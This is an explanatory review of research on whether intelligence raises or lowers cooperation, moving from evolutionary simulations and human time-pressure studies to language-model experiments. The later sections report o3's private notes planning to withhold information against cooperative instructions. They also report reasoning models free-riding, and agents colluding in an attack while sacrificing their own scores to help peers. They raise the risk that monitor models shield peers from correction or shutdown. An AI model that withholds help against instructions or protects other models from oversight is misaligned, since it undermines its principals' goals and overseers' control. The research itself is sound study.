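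Generations with more neurons tended to cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma (rank correlation ρ = −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1). In the snowdrift game the correlation was 0.009, which is statistically significant only because the sample included half a million generations. In both games, the level of cooperation also varied more when agents had more neurons, so intelligent populations included both the most cooperative and some of the least cooperative.

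McNally and colleagues explain these swings as a cycle. In a population of defectors, networks that respond to their partner's behaviour can cooperate with one another while withholding help from defectors. Many of these networks resemble tit-for-tat, and others resemble Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move if it brought a good result and otherwise switches. They spread, and cooperation becomes common. But when nearly everyone cooperates, there is little need to watch for cheats, and agents that always cooperate do just as well with fewer neurons. As these agents spread, the population becomes open to exploitation. Some exploiters always defect, while others are clever "false cooperators" that begin by helping and then stop. Cooperation collapses, and the cycle can begin again.

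During parts of this cycle, intelligence makes more intelligence useful. A network that can recognise its opponent's strategy can adjust to it, which favours opponents that can disguise theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first networks to benefit from extra neurons are mostly uncooperative ones that exploit the little cooperation there is. More cooperative networks benefit later, once at least half of all moves are cooperative.

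The negative correlation between neuron number and cooperation is hard to interpret because the two evolved together. Some of the correlation may arise because scarce cooperation favours mean but complicated strategies, rather than because extra neurons make agents meaner. The networks' design may also contribute, since agents whose moves depend on their partner's behaviour make more random errors than agents that always do the same thing, and errors can set off rounds of retaliation. To isolate the effect of intelligence, a researcher would have to fix the number of neurons at different levels and let only the behaviour evolve.

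### Apples and wolves

Whether ability encourages defection may also depend on how hard it is to defect. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of selfish agents in two grid-based games. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its default networks were small, with only two hidden layers of 32 units each. But it showed that the same increase in capability can raise defection in one game and lower it in another.

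In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears for a while, leaving its rival alone with the apples. Firing earns no reward in itself, and the researchers counted frequent firing as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When either catches it, any wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Here defection means hunting alone.

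Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other, but hitting a moving rival with the beam takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler. To hunt together, the wolves have to find each other first, or one has to find the prey and wait for the other to arrive. On this account, extra capacity helps agents learn whatever is both difficult and profitable, whether that is aggression or teamwork. This explanation fits the results, but making the beam easier to aim would test it more directly.

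The games' payoffs alone would not have predicted the difference, because the researchers found prisoner's dilemmas in both games when they paired cooperative and aggressive agents and averaged their earnings. Models in which agents simply choose "cooperate" or "defect", such as the automata and the evolving networks, leave out the work of carrying out that choice.

Although valuing the future more gives agents a stronger reason to cooperate in the repeated donation game, it made them defect more in both of these games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival helps an agent only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed. The agents also treated each other as part of the environment and did not consider how the other might learn to respond, so the prospect of long-term retaliation could do little to restrain them.

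Aggression also depended on how scarce the apples were. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the patient agents left each other alone, because they had nothing to gain by fighting. Aggression was most common when apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time.

### Thinking twice

People often cooperate with strangers they will never meet again, although they would gain more by acting selfishly. Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, proposed that they do so partly because they do not stop to calculate. In their evolutionary model, an agent can act on intuition, which takes no extra effort but produces the same response in every situation, or deliberate and adapt its response to the situation. Deliberating takes time and effort, which the model represents by reducing the agent's payoff by an amount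 that varies randomly from one encounter to the next.

In a share 1 − p of encounters, agents play a single anonymous donation game, where defecting earns more than cooperating. The remaining share p have future consequences, so cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates. In these encounters, two cooperators still earn b − c each, but if either defects, both get nothing.

Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, set out the two strategies that can be stable in this model. One always defects and never deliberates. The other is possible if p is above c/b. It cooperates by intuition, and deliberates whenever doing so costs less than

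T = c(1 − p).

In this strategy, an agent cooperates by intuition and defects only if deliberation reveals a one-shot game. Intuition already gives the right answer in encounters with future consequences, which make up a share p of the total, so deliberation helps only in one-shot games. There it saves the agent the cost c of cooperating, so its expected benefit is c(1 − p). If cooperating gives the partner a benefit b = 4 and c = 1, selection favours the strategy once p reaches about 0.3.

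In the model, therefore, making deliberation easier can reduce both helping and average payoffs. Suppose p = 0.8 and deliberating lowers an agent's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Then T is 0.2, so agents deliberate in 20% of encounters and help in 80% of one-shot games. Their average payoff is about 2.86 per encounter. If deliberating never lowered the payoff by more than 0.2, they would always deliberate and never help in a one-shot game. Their average payoff would fall to 2.30, because each refusal leaves the agent better off by 1 but its partner worse off by 4.

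Less reliable deliberation can instead increase cooperation. Bear and colleagues considered agents whose deliberation sometimes confuses the two kinds of encounter, so they risk defecting when cooperating would benefit them more. If deliberation is 90% accurate, the paper's formula implies that agents stop deliberating once p exceeds 0.75 and then cooperate with everyone. If intuition can also pick up some cues about the situation, selection may favour agents that follow them, and deliberation can then correct an impulse to defect when cooperating would be better for the agent.

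Having few neighbours also reduces deliberation. In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) placed 100 agents on networks where each met only its neighbours. When agents had fewer neighbours, they deliberated less, and intuitive cooperation evolved at lower values of p. Neighbours tend to have the same strategy, so an agent that switches to defection will often meet others that have also switched. When agents had fewer than b/c neighbours (four in this model), selection favoured cooperation at every value of p.

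Critics have questioned whether evolution would always lead agents to use deliberation in this selfish way. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) notes that selection in Bear and Rand's model never favours agents that deliberate to override an impulse to defect. Mosleh and Rand acknowledge that this result depends on assuming that all deliberation costs within the range are equally likely. With other distributions, agents can evolve to defect by intuition and cooperate after deliberating. The distribution matters because deliberating in order to cooperate is worthwhile only if the partner is likely to do the same.

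Even the intuitive cooperators in this model have no concern for anyone. They help strangers because they carry over a habit that usually benefits them. An agent with enough concern for its partner would still want to help after working out that the game was one-shot.

### People under time pressure

Researchers have tested the model's main prediction by making some participants decide quickly and others slowly. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* describes the work of Rand, Greene and Nowak, who found that participants cooperated more when encouraged to rely on intuition than when encouraged to reflect.

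*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants in total. Studies of this kind encourage intuition with methods such as putting people under time pressure, giving them a second demanding task or asking them to trust their gut feelings. As predicted, encouraging intuition raised cooperation in games where defecting always earned a player more, but had no effect where cooperating could be in a player's interest. Rand found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

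A large preregistered replication then tested time pressure in one-shot games across many laboratories and did not confirm that it caused people to cooperate more. Mosleh and Rand reply that 66% of participants in the time-pressure group missed the deadline. This is a serious problem, because keeping the slow participants weakens the comparison, while removing them leaves an unrepresentative group of fast deciders. Mosleh and Rand add that a later preregistered study solved the problem and again found more cooperation under time pressure. But Rand helped originate the hypothesis, and the missed deadlines show only that the replication was a poor test of it, not that a better test would have confirmed it.

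Later experiments also disagree. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that improved tests support the hypothesis. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that people became more selfish under extreme time pressure and when tired by an earlier task. The latter paper suggests that cooperation may first rise and then fall as people think longer. People need a little thought to recognise that an unfamiliar game resembles something they know, and only then can they apply a habit learned in daily life. With more thought, they might realise that they can gain by defecting.

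Time pressure may increase cooperation in some circumstances, but the evidence is too inconsistent to show that deliberation generally makes people more selfish. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2020 meta-analysis by Kvarven and colleagues among the work that shows a mixed pattern, with results varying by the type of behaviour, the incentives and the way researchers encouraged intuition.

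D'Ecclesiis and colleagues looked for differences between people that might explain the inconsistency. In their experiment, 652 participants in Venice each chose one of three ways to divide 96 points among four people:

| | Choice A | Choice B | Choice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant making the choice | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Second person | 51 | 45 | 42 |
| Third person | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Fourth person | 6 | 9 | 12 |

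The researchers scored the choices from 1 for A to 3 for C, the most prosocial option. Choosing C instead of A cost the participant six points, or €0.18. Participants also completed a questionnaire on how often they try to see things from other people's point of view.

Among people who scored high on perspective-taking, those who took longer to decide were less generous, by 0.04 points on the three-point scale for every ten extra seconds. Among low scorers, those who took longer were slightly more generous, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suggest that people who readily take another's perspective notice at once how their choice affects others, so further thought draws their attention to what they would give up by being generous. People who take others' perspectives less readily may need more time to consider them at all.

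The pattern was reversed for concern for others, measured on a separate scale of sympathy and compassion. People who scored high on this scale tended to be more generous when they took longer to decide. If this difference is real, extra thought helps people act on whatever they care about, and the people it makes less generous may be those who understand others but don't feel much for them.

These small effects are weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers did not control how long people took to decide, and slow decisions can reflect a hard choice or an internal conflict instead of careful reasoning. They also decided to analyse decision times only after registering their plan. The game differs from a social dilemma because every option gives the group the same total. Someone might choose C to make the shares more equal, whether or not they cared about the recipients.

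### Ability and generosity to strangers

The time someone spends on a choice is a poor measure of how well they can think. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues therefore also gave their participants a five-question cognitive reflection test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. The test is a proxy for the ability or willingness to check a first impression, although skill with numbers also raises scores. Across 649 people, they found no clear link between test scores and generosity. Each extra correct answer was associated with a change of −0.018 on the three-point scale, well within the range that chance could produce. Perspective-taking did not alter this result.

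An average near zero can hide opposite tendencies in different groups. An earlier experiment by Pancotto and Righi (2021) used the same kind of division task, along with a separate guessing game that distinguished naïve players from strategic ones. Higher scores on the reflection test went with more generosity among naïve players but less among strategic players. This fits the suspicion that reasoning makes people selfish when they use it to calculate their advantage, but the researchers did not assign these traits, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

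Other research reviewed by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suggests that reflective people may be better at restraining an urge to harm others without being more willing to help them. They may also pay more attention to a group's total payoff and less to how equally it is shared. A reflective person could then look generous in a public goods game, where giving increases the total, and selfish in a task like the one in Venice, where it does not.

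Whether people cooperate may depend more on what they think about than on how well they reason. *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm* distinguishes rational deliberation, in which players consider how to maximise their own profit, from empathic deliberation, in which they consider the other player's feelings. It cites experiments by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which encouraging empathy increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Most time-pressure experiments compare fast decisions with slow ones without controlling what players think about in the extra time.

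The one-shot results are compatible with the much clearer advantage that high scorers had in Proto and colleagues' repeated games, where players gained by cooperating. One-shot games remove that incentive, and ability then only weakly predicts whether someone will help.

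## Whether more capable language models cooperate more or less

Experiments on people have produced mixed results on whether longer thought makes them more selfish in one-shot games. The question is easier to test with language models, because researchers can vary how much a model reasons or replace it with a larger one from the same family. The results depend on how researchers measure capability. Models that reasoned at length in 2024 and 2025 mostly cooperated less in social dilemmas. But in a bargaining game with people, the two sides gained more in total with a larger model than with a smaller one. Among eight models that could help each other without giving anything up, general ability did not predict how well they did.

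### Reasoning in one-shot games

Li and Shirado had OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, play a one-shot public goods game, and it almost always contributed. In the game, four players start with 100 points each, and their contributions are doubled and split equally among all four. A player who contributes all 100 points therefore loses 50 and gives the other three 150 in total. When the model had to reason in five or six written steps before answering, cooperation fell by about 60%. With 15 steps, it contributed in only 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

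One five-step sequence suggests how this happened. The model clarified the objective, considered the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, compared them, and made ensuring its self-interest the last step. The prompt explained the rules but mentioned no goal, so the model added a selfish one while reasoning.

Li and Shirado also compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models, running 100 trials of each game. In the dictator game, a player decides how many of 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double.

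| Model | Average share given, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
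| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version was less generous in every family, but the size of the drop varied greatly. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, and Claude barely changed in either social dilemma. Claude also provides the cleanest comparison in the table because it is one model with extended thinking switched on or off, whereas GPT-4o and o1 are separate models whose training may differ in other ways.

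The dictator game results don't fit well with Li and Shirado's name for this pattern, "calculated greed". A greedy player would keep all 100 points, but o1 did so in only 16% of trials. It gave away 42 points on average in that game, where giving created no extra value, yet usually refused to give in the prisoner's dilemma, where the points would have doubled. A player with a fixed concern weight α would instead be more willing to give in the prisoner's dilemma, since it would give there if α were above 0.5 but in the dictator game only if α were above 1.

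The reasoning models may have predicted that their partner would defect, and defected to avoid ending with nothing while the partner had 300. They may also have recognised a famous problem and given the textbook answer. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The reasoning models did not become more hostile. When another player took points from a third, GPT-4o gave up 6 points to punish the offender in 98% of trials, and o1 did so in 59%. A selfish player would never do this, because it gains nothing from punishing. In the DeepSeek and Claude families, reasoning increased punishment in some games and reduced it in others.

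Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback made models generous by default, while reasoning methods carried over a competitive approach from programs built to win at poker. They did not test this possible explanation.

Newer models defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason first. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including some from Google's Gemini 3 series, in four such games, and all six defected throughout. Tewolde and colleagues say their agents were instructed to pursue selfish goals, which weakens the result as evidence of a trend. GPT-4o had no such instructions in Li and Shirado's games, so its high cooperation rates are not directly comparable.

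One of the four games, the traveller's dilemma, shows how selfish reasoning can lower payoffs even in a single round. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise the player who named the lower price receives it plus $2, and the other receives the lower price minus $2. If both say $5, they get $5 each, but either could get $6 by saying $4 instead. If each expects the other to say $4, $3 is the better choice, and the same reasoning then leads from $3 to $2. Players who reason this way to the end get $2 each, less than they would have earned if both had stopped earlier, as with backward induction in the repeated donation game.

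### Repeated games with rewards and punishments

Language models also influence one another when they play repeatedly. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. Groups with only GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, close to the 4,000 possible under full cooperation, while groups with only o1 agents gained 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. The o1 agents became more cooperative, but GPT-4o's cooperation fell by more, and the overall cooperation rate ended below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding, even though each additional o1 agent lowered the group's earnings.

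People often stop this kind of decline by punishing free-riders, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their seven agents the same option. In each round, an agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then contributed up to 20 tokens. An agent in the sanctioning group could spend a token to give another member one token, or to take three away. The researchers ran these games between January and March 2025, and these are some of the results:

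| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Choices to contribute 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
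| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |

Llama, an open model from Meta, contributed about as much as the people in the experiment that inspired this one, who averaged 18.3 tokens. But those people used punishment more than reward, by 1.66 to 1, while every language model used reward more, and GPT-4o used no punishment.

The agents' explanations suggest that some of the cooperation came from a mistake. In one round, Llama contributed all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But all seven agents shared the pool, so contributing everything would have reduced Llama's payoff unless it attracted enough rewards, a possibility Llama also mentioned. Another agent, o1-mini, also gave its own payoff as a reason, but it correctly stated that contributing nothing would maximise that payoff in a group without sanctions.

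That contrast rests on two examples. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the agents' explanations more widely. Cooperative arguments appeared 63 percentage points more often in explanations from increasingly cooperative groups than in those from groups where cooperation collapsed. However, a model's explanation may not reveal what caused its choice.

The o3-mini results only partly fit the paper's title, *Corrupted by Reasoning*. The study tested only this model at several levels of reasoning effort, and its contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Its payoff fell because the agents punished each other more. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment removes four tokens from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, the agents would have earned 45.6, 46.6 and 47.5 tokens per round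 at those contribution levels. The actual payoffs were lower by 1.9, 5.2 and 10.6 tokens.

At high effort, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have received if they had all contributed nothing and left each other alone. More reasoning was associated with higher contributions and lower welfare. The high-effort figures could easily change in a repeat because they come from a single run, in which agents gave at least 15 tokens in 66% of choices and five or fewer in 30%. But the pattern at low and medium effort also counts against the idea that more reasoning simply makes a model free-ride.

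### When helping costs nothing

In these games, an agent that refuses to help may be correctly maximizing its own payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) rules out that explanation by studying a setting where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of the same model worked for 20 rounds in a simulated company. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, such as a department's budget. The agents started with different pieces, and a public directory listed who held what.

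An agent could request information, send it to others while keeping its own copy, and submit completed tasks, as many times per turn as it liked. Submitting a task earned an agent $10,000, while sending information neither cost nor earned anything. Every agent's prompt included instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others. Since c, the cost of helping in the donation game, was zero here, either concern for the others or a willingness to follow instructions would have been enough reason to help.

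A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every completed task finished 204 tasks on average. Yadav and colleagues treated this as the ceiling. To find out why the models fell short of it, they then automated either the requests or the help. With requests automated, an agent still had to decide whether to answer others, which was meant to measure willingness. With help automated, it received whatever it asked for but had to ask for the right things and submit its own tasks, which was meant to measure competence. The first three columns give completed tasks as a share of the ceiling:

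| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Help automated | Requests answered with nothing automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 108.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 65.9% |
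| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 77.0% |

(Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 100% in the last column because it also sent information that nobody had requested.)

The low totals had different causes. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well once the system made its requests for it, so its main weakness was asking for what it needed. OpenAI's o3 did badly even when other agents' requests arrived automatically, but it came close to the maximum when the system answered requests for it, so it could evidently do the work.

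The models' private notes support the view that o3 was withholding information on purpose. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 notes for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found them in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 planned to use a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Making help conditional can protect an agent when it has to give something up to help, as in the repeated donation game, but here it delayed everyone's work.

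General ability did not predict performance. Yadav and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, as a proxy for ability and found a correlation of only 0.16 with completed tasks. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. But higher capability did not guarantee better teamwork, since o3 completed only a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini.

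### Unwilling or overloaded

The results for o3-mini do not fit the division between willingness and competence. When no steps were automated, it answered 94.6% of requests and reached half the maximum output. When the system made the requests automatically, which should have helped, its output fell to 17.2% of the maximum. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that fail to cooperate.

Too many messages may be a better explanation. The system asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, while o3-mini had sent fewer requests when it chose them itself. Messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. The agents still answered 76.5% of requests, down from 94.6%, but that drop matters when a task needs several pieces. If four pieces each have one holder who answers with probability 0.946, all four arrive together about 80% of the time. At 0.765, that falls to about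 34%, so the agent more often has to wait for the rest.

The agents also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they had all the information, compared with 95.4% before. Submitting a completed task benefits both the agent and the group, so an agent that was merely unwilling to help others would still do it. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's private notes mentioned withholding or bargaining. Those notes came from runs that averaged 27 completed tasks, compared with 103 in the main test, so o3-mini gave little sign of refusing on purpose even when it performed badly.

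Overload may have contributed to o3's low score too. It submitted all of its completed tasks when the system handled the help, but less than half when requests were automated or when nothing was. Its notes are good evidence that it was also unwilling to help. Automating requests isolates willingness only if an agent can keep up with them, so a fairer test would limit how many arrive each turn.

### What made the models share more

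Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. One added explicit instructions to request what was needed, send what others asked for and submit tasks as soon as possible. Another paid an agent $1,000 for each piece of information it shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages and the agent's own earlier private notes. These are the changes in the number of completed tasks:

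| Model | Explicit instructions | Payment for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

Payment nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, as one would expect if it had been unwilling to share for nothing. Payment helped o3-mini less than either of the other remedies did, which fits the view that its problem was overload. GPT-5-mini is harder to classify because it looked unwilling when the researchers automated requests, but exact instructions helped it more than payment did.

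GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output when it had less information, though only from 12 tasks to 25. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing other agents' revenues made some models competitive, while Claude Sonnet 4 used the same information to coordinate. Both could be true, but restricting the information also erased the agents' memory of their own private notes, so the change in output may have had nothing to do with comparing revenues.

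These remedies show how much a model's cooperation can depend on the wording of its task. The agents already had instructions to maximise the group's revenue, which required sharing on request, but several models did far better when the prompt spelled out the steps.

### Size and coordination

Agents can also fail to cooperate because they don't know what their partners will do. In a pure coordination game, two players who cannot communicate might each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Neither has any reason to exploit the other. People often succeed by choosing a number that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100.

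In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave coordination games to more than 20 models, using questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to choose as if coordinating with a partner, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They relied too much on cues such as an option's position and too little on what people would find culturally familiar. Asking them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to human level or above.

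More reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to coordinate. The model can reason at low, medium or high effort, and higher effort sometimes made its choices less coordinated. It often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option on a randomly ordered list, so another agent doing the same could easily end up with a different answer.

Model size had a clearer effect in a bargaining game, where the players' interests partly conflict. Two players see disks of different values on a board and separately assign each disk to themselves or to the other. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Aharon and colleagues matched the choices of GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B with choices students made in an earlier experiment.

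With the ordinary prompt, the smaller and larger models both earned 28.5 points on average, but the human player's average rose from 18.8 with the smaller model to 32.0 with the larger one. This raised the combined payoff from 47 to 61. When the prompt told the model to be greedy, the human player's average still rose, from 15.0 to 31.5. The larger model was better at avoiding disputes that lost both players points, which can benefit a partner without any concern for the partner's welfare.

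Reasoning effort again made little difference. Combined payoffs with the ordinary prompt, averaged over the two models, were about 53 points at low effort, 55 at medium and 54 at high. Size and reasoning effort are both common proxies for capability, so studies that use only one of them could easily reach different conclusions depending on which they use.

### Contracts and mediators

A selfish but capable agent may still cooperate if the rules make cooperation worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues tested four ways of changing the rules, which they call mechanisms. Their prisoner's dilemma is a donation game in which each player starts with one point and can cooperate by giving it up so that the other player gets two. Two cooperators end with 2 points each, and two defectors end with 1 each. If only one defects, the defector ends with 3 and the cooperator with 0.

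The players could, for example, sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator gives that cooperator 1.5 points. Defecting on a cooperator would then earn 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector would earn 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting too. A selfish player who signed would therefore cooperate whatever the other does. Any transfer above 1 point would have this effect. The contract only moves points between the players, but they need some way to enforce it.

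A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Suppose each player may let a mediator choose for it. The mediator has promised to cooperate for both players if both use it and, if only one player uses it, to defect for that player. If both use the mediator, each gets 2. If only one does, that player gets at least 1, which is no worse than if it had defected itself.

The other two mechanisms are repetition, in which agents play the same partner each round, and reputation, in which they meet a new partner each round and see its record. All four can in theory make cooperation stable among selfish players, but contracts and mediation were the most effective in practice. The cooperation that repetition produced fell sharply when partners varied.

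Contracts and mediators may work better than reputation because agents have to guess less. An agent that relies on reputation can misjudge another's justified refusal to cooperate, but with a suitable contract it only has to compare its own payoffs.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if models that earned more became more common. This selection favours defection in the original dilemmas, but with the mechanisms in place it increased cooperation and raised average payoffs. The agents usually justified their choices at least partly by their own gain, so this cooperation did not depend on prosocial values. It would probably be more reliable among capable models than weak ones, provided that the capable models could not break the contract or deceive the mediator.

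### How models treat one another

Most of these experiments measure an agent's choices in artificial games. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026), Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo instead placed newer models in realistic work and looked for signs that they cared about other AI agents. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. This is close to concern for others, but applied to AI agents, which may or may not have any welfare.

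The study used seven settings. In one, a model managed another agent whose work had received abusive comments, and the researchers checked whether the model offered comfort or reported the reviewer. In another, a model's jobs filled a shared computing queue and would barely meet their deadline, and a second agent could not start unless the model gave up some places. In a third, the model saw a message from another agent struggling with a difficult proof. In a fourth, a user asked the model to design an experiment that might harm an AI subject, such as giving it an impossible task.

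Averaged over all seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard, followed by Kimi K3, while GPT-5.5 showed the least and Grok 4.3 the second least. Rankings based on kind words and on sacrifices would look very different. Grok almost never comforted another agent, but it was the most willing to give up its own jobs in the queue, followed by GPT-5.5. Claude offered a lot of comfort but relatively little material help. All three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, so a replication by another group would be useful.

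The study did not test whether more capable models show more regard. It compared leading models from five developers, so differences between them could come from their training rather than their capability. The same model also behaved differently depending on its role. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a distressed agent 43% of the time when they were managing it, but only 14% when it was a peer.

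Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for another agent when helping required Claude to give up less, when the agent expressed more distress, and when the agent had more parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size. The formula αb − c predicts the first two effects, because giving up less lowers c and greater distress suggests a larger benefit, b. The third is harder to interpret. Claude may have treated size as a sign that the agent was more likely to have feelings, or given more weight to an agent that seemed more important.

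The models' regard for another agent also depended on who that agent was. Claude and Gemini showed more regard for agents from their own model family, while Grok showed less for other Groks. These differences were as large as 13 percentage points across all settings, and in a single setting a model's regard could vary by up to 75 points depending on the recipient. If this regard reflects concern for others, it shows the kind of partiality that Singer expected reasoning to correct. The bias could also come from trust, because a model may have better grounds for predicting how a similar model will behave.

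Cassel and colleagues call the behaviour "apparent" welfare regard because they did not establish what caused it. Claude might share computing time to serve some larger goal. It might add protections to an experiment, such as a way for the subject to leave, because it reacts to anything that resembles harm, without considering the subject. Researchers could try to separate these motives by examining the model's internal workings or by changing one feature of a situation at a time, but this study did not use either method for that purpose.

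Greater regard between AI agents could also be dangerous for people. Developers often use one model to monitor another, and a monitor that cared about the other model might protect it from correction or shutdown. Cassel and colleagues point to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents cooperated in an attack. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that agents had joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some had sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others. The agents may have cared about one another or regarded the whole group as a single self, but either way their cooperation harmed people outside the group.

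## What happens in simulated societies of capable agents

A game between a few language models leaves out much of what makes a society hard to run. Members of a society compete for resources that may be scarce, and many of their choices affect groups so large that nobody notices what one member does. They copy people who seem to be doing well, so a profitable habit can spread even if few people had it at first. They also live together long enough for small grudges and mistakes to build up. Most of the simulations that add these features date from 2026. They differ in whether their results reflect the agents' ability, their values or the instructions that researchers gave them.

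### Too few chargers

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents that compete for a shared resource. The most important factor in the study is the capacity-to-population ratio, C/N, where C is the number of agents the resource can serve at once and N is the number that might want it. For seven electric cars, the ratio is 0.29 with two chargers and 0.71 with five.

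In every round, each agent either tries to use the resource or holds back, without knowing C or N. If there is room for everyone who tries, they gain a point and the agents that held back lose one. If too many try, the resource overloads and the agents that held back gain the point instead.

Johnson compared five populations of seven agents. The simplest agents try at random, with probability C/N. The others use small language models to predict demand from recent demand figures. A program turns each prediction into a probability that there will be room, and the agent tends either to follow it or to do the opposite. In some populations the agents run on different models, and in some they learn by adjusting this tendency. Agents in the most sophisticated population run on different models, learn, and form tribes with others like themselves.

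When the ratio was below about 0.5, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least often, and identical models that learned overloaded it most often. Above about 0.6, the populations that combined different models with learning almost never overloaded it.

Johnson attributes this to how the agents group together. In the population with tribes, three agents usually follow the prediction, three do the opposite, and one acts alone. When one bloc tries for a charger, the other tends to hold back, so demand stays around three or four even when there are more chargers. Either bloc is enough to overload two chargers, but five can serve one bloc and the lone agent, and are overloaded only if both blocs try at once.

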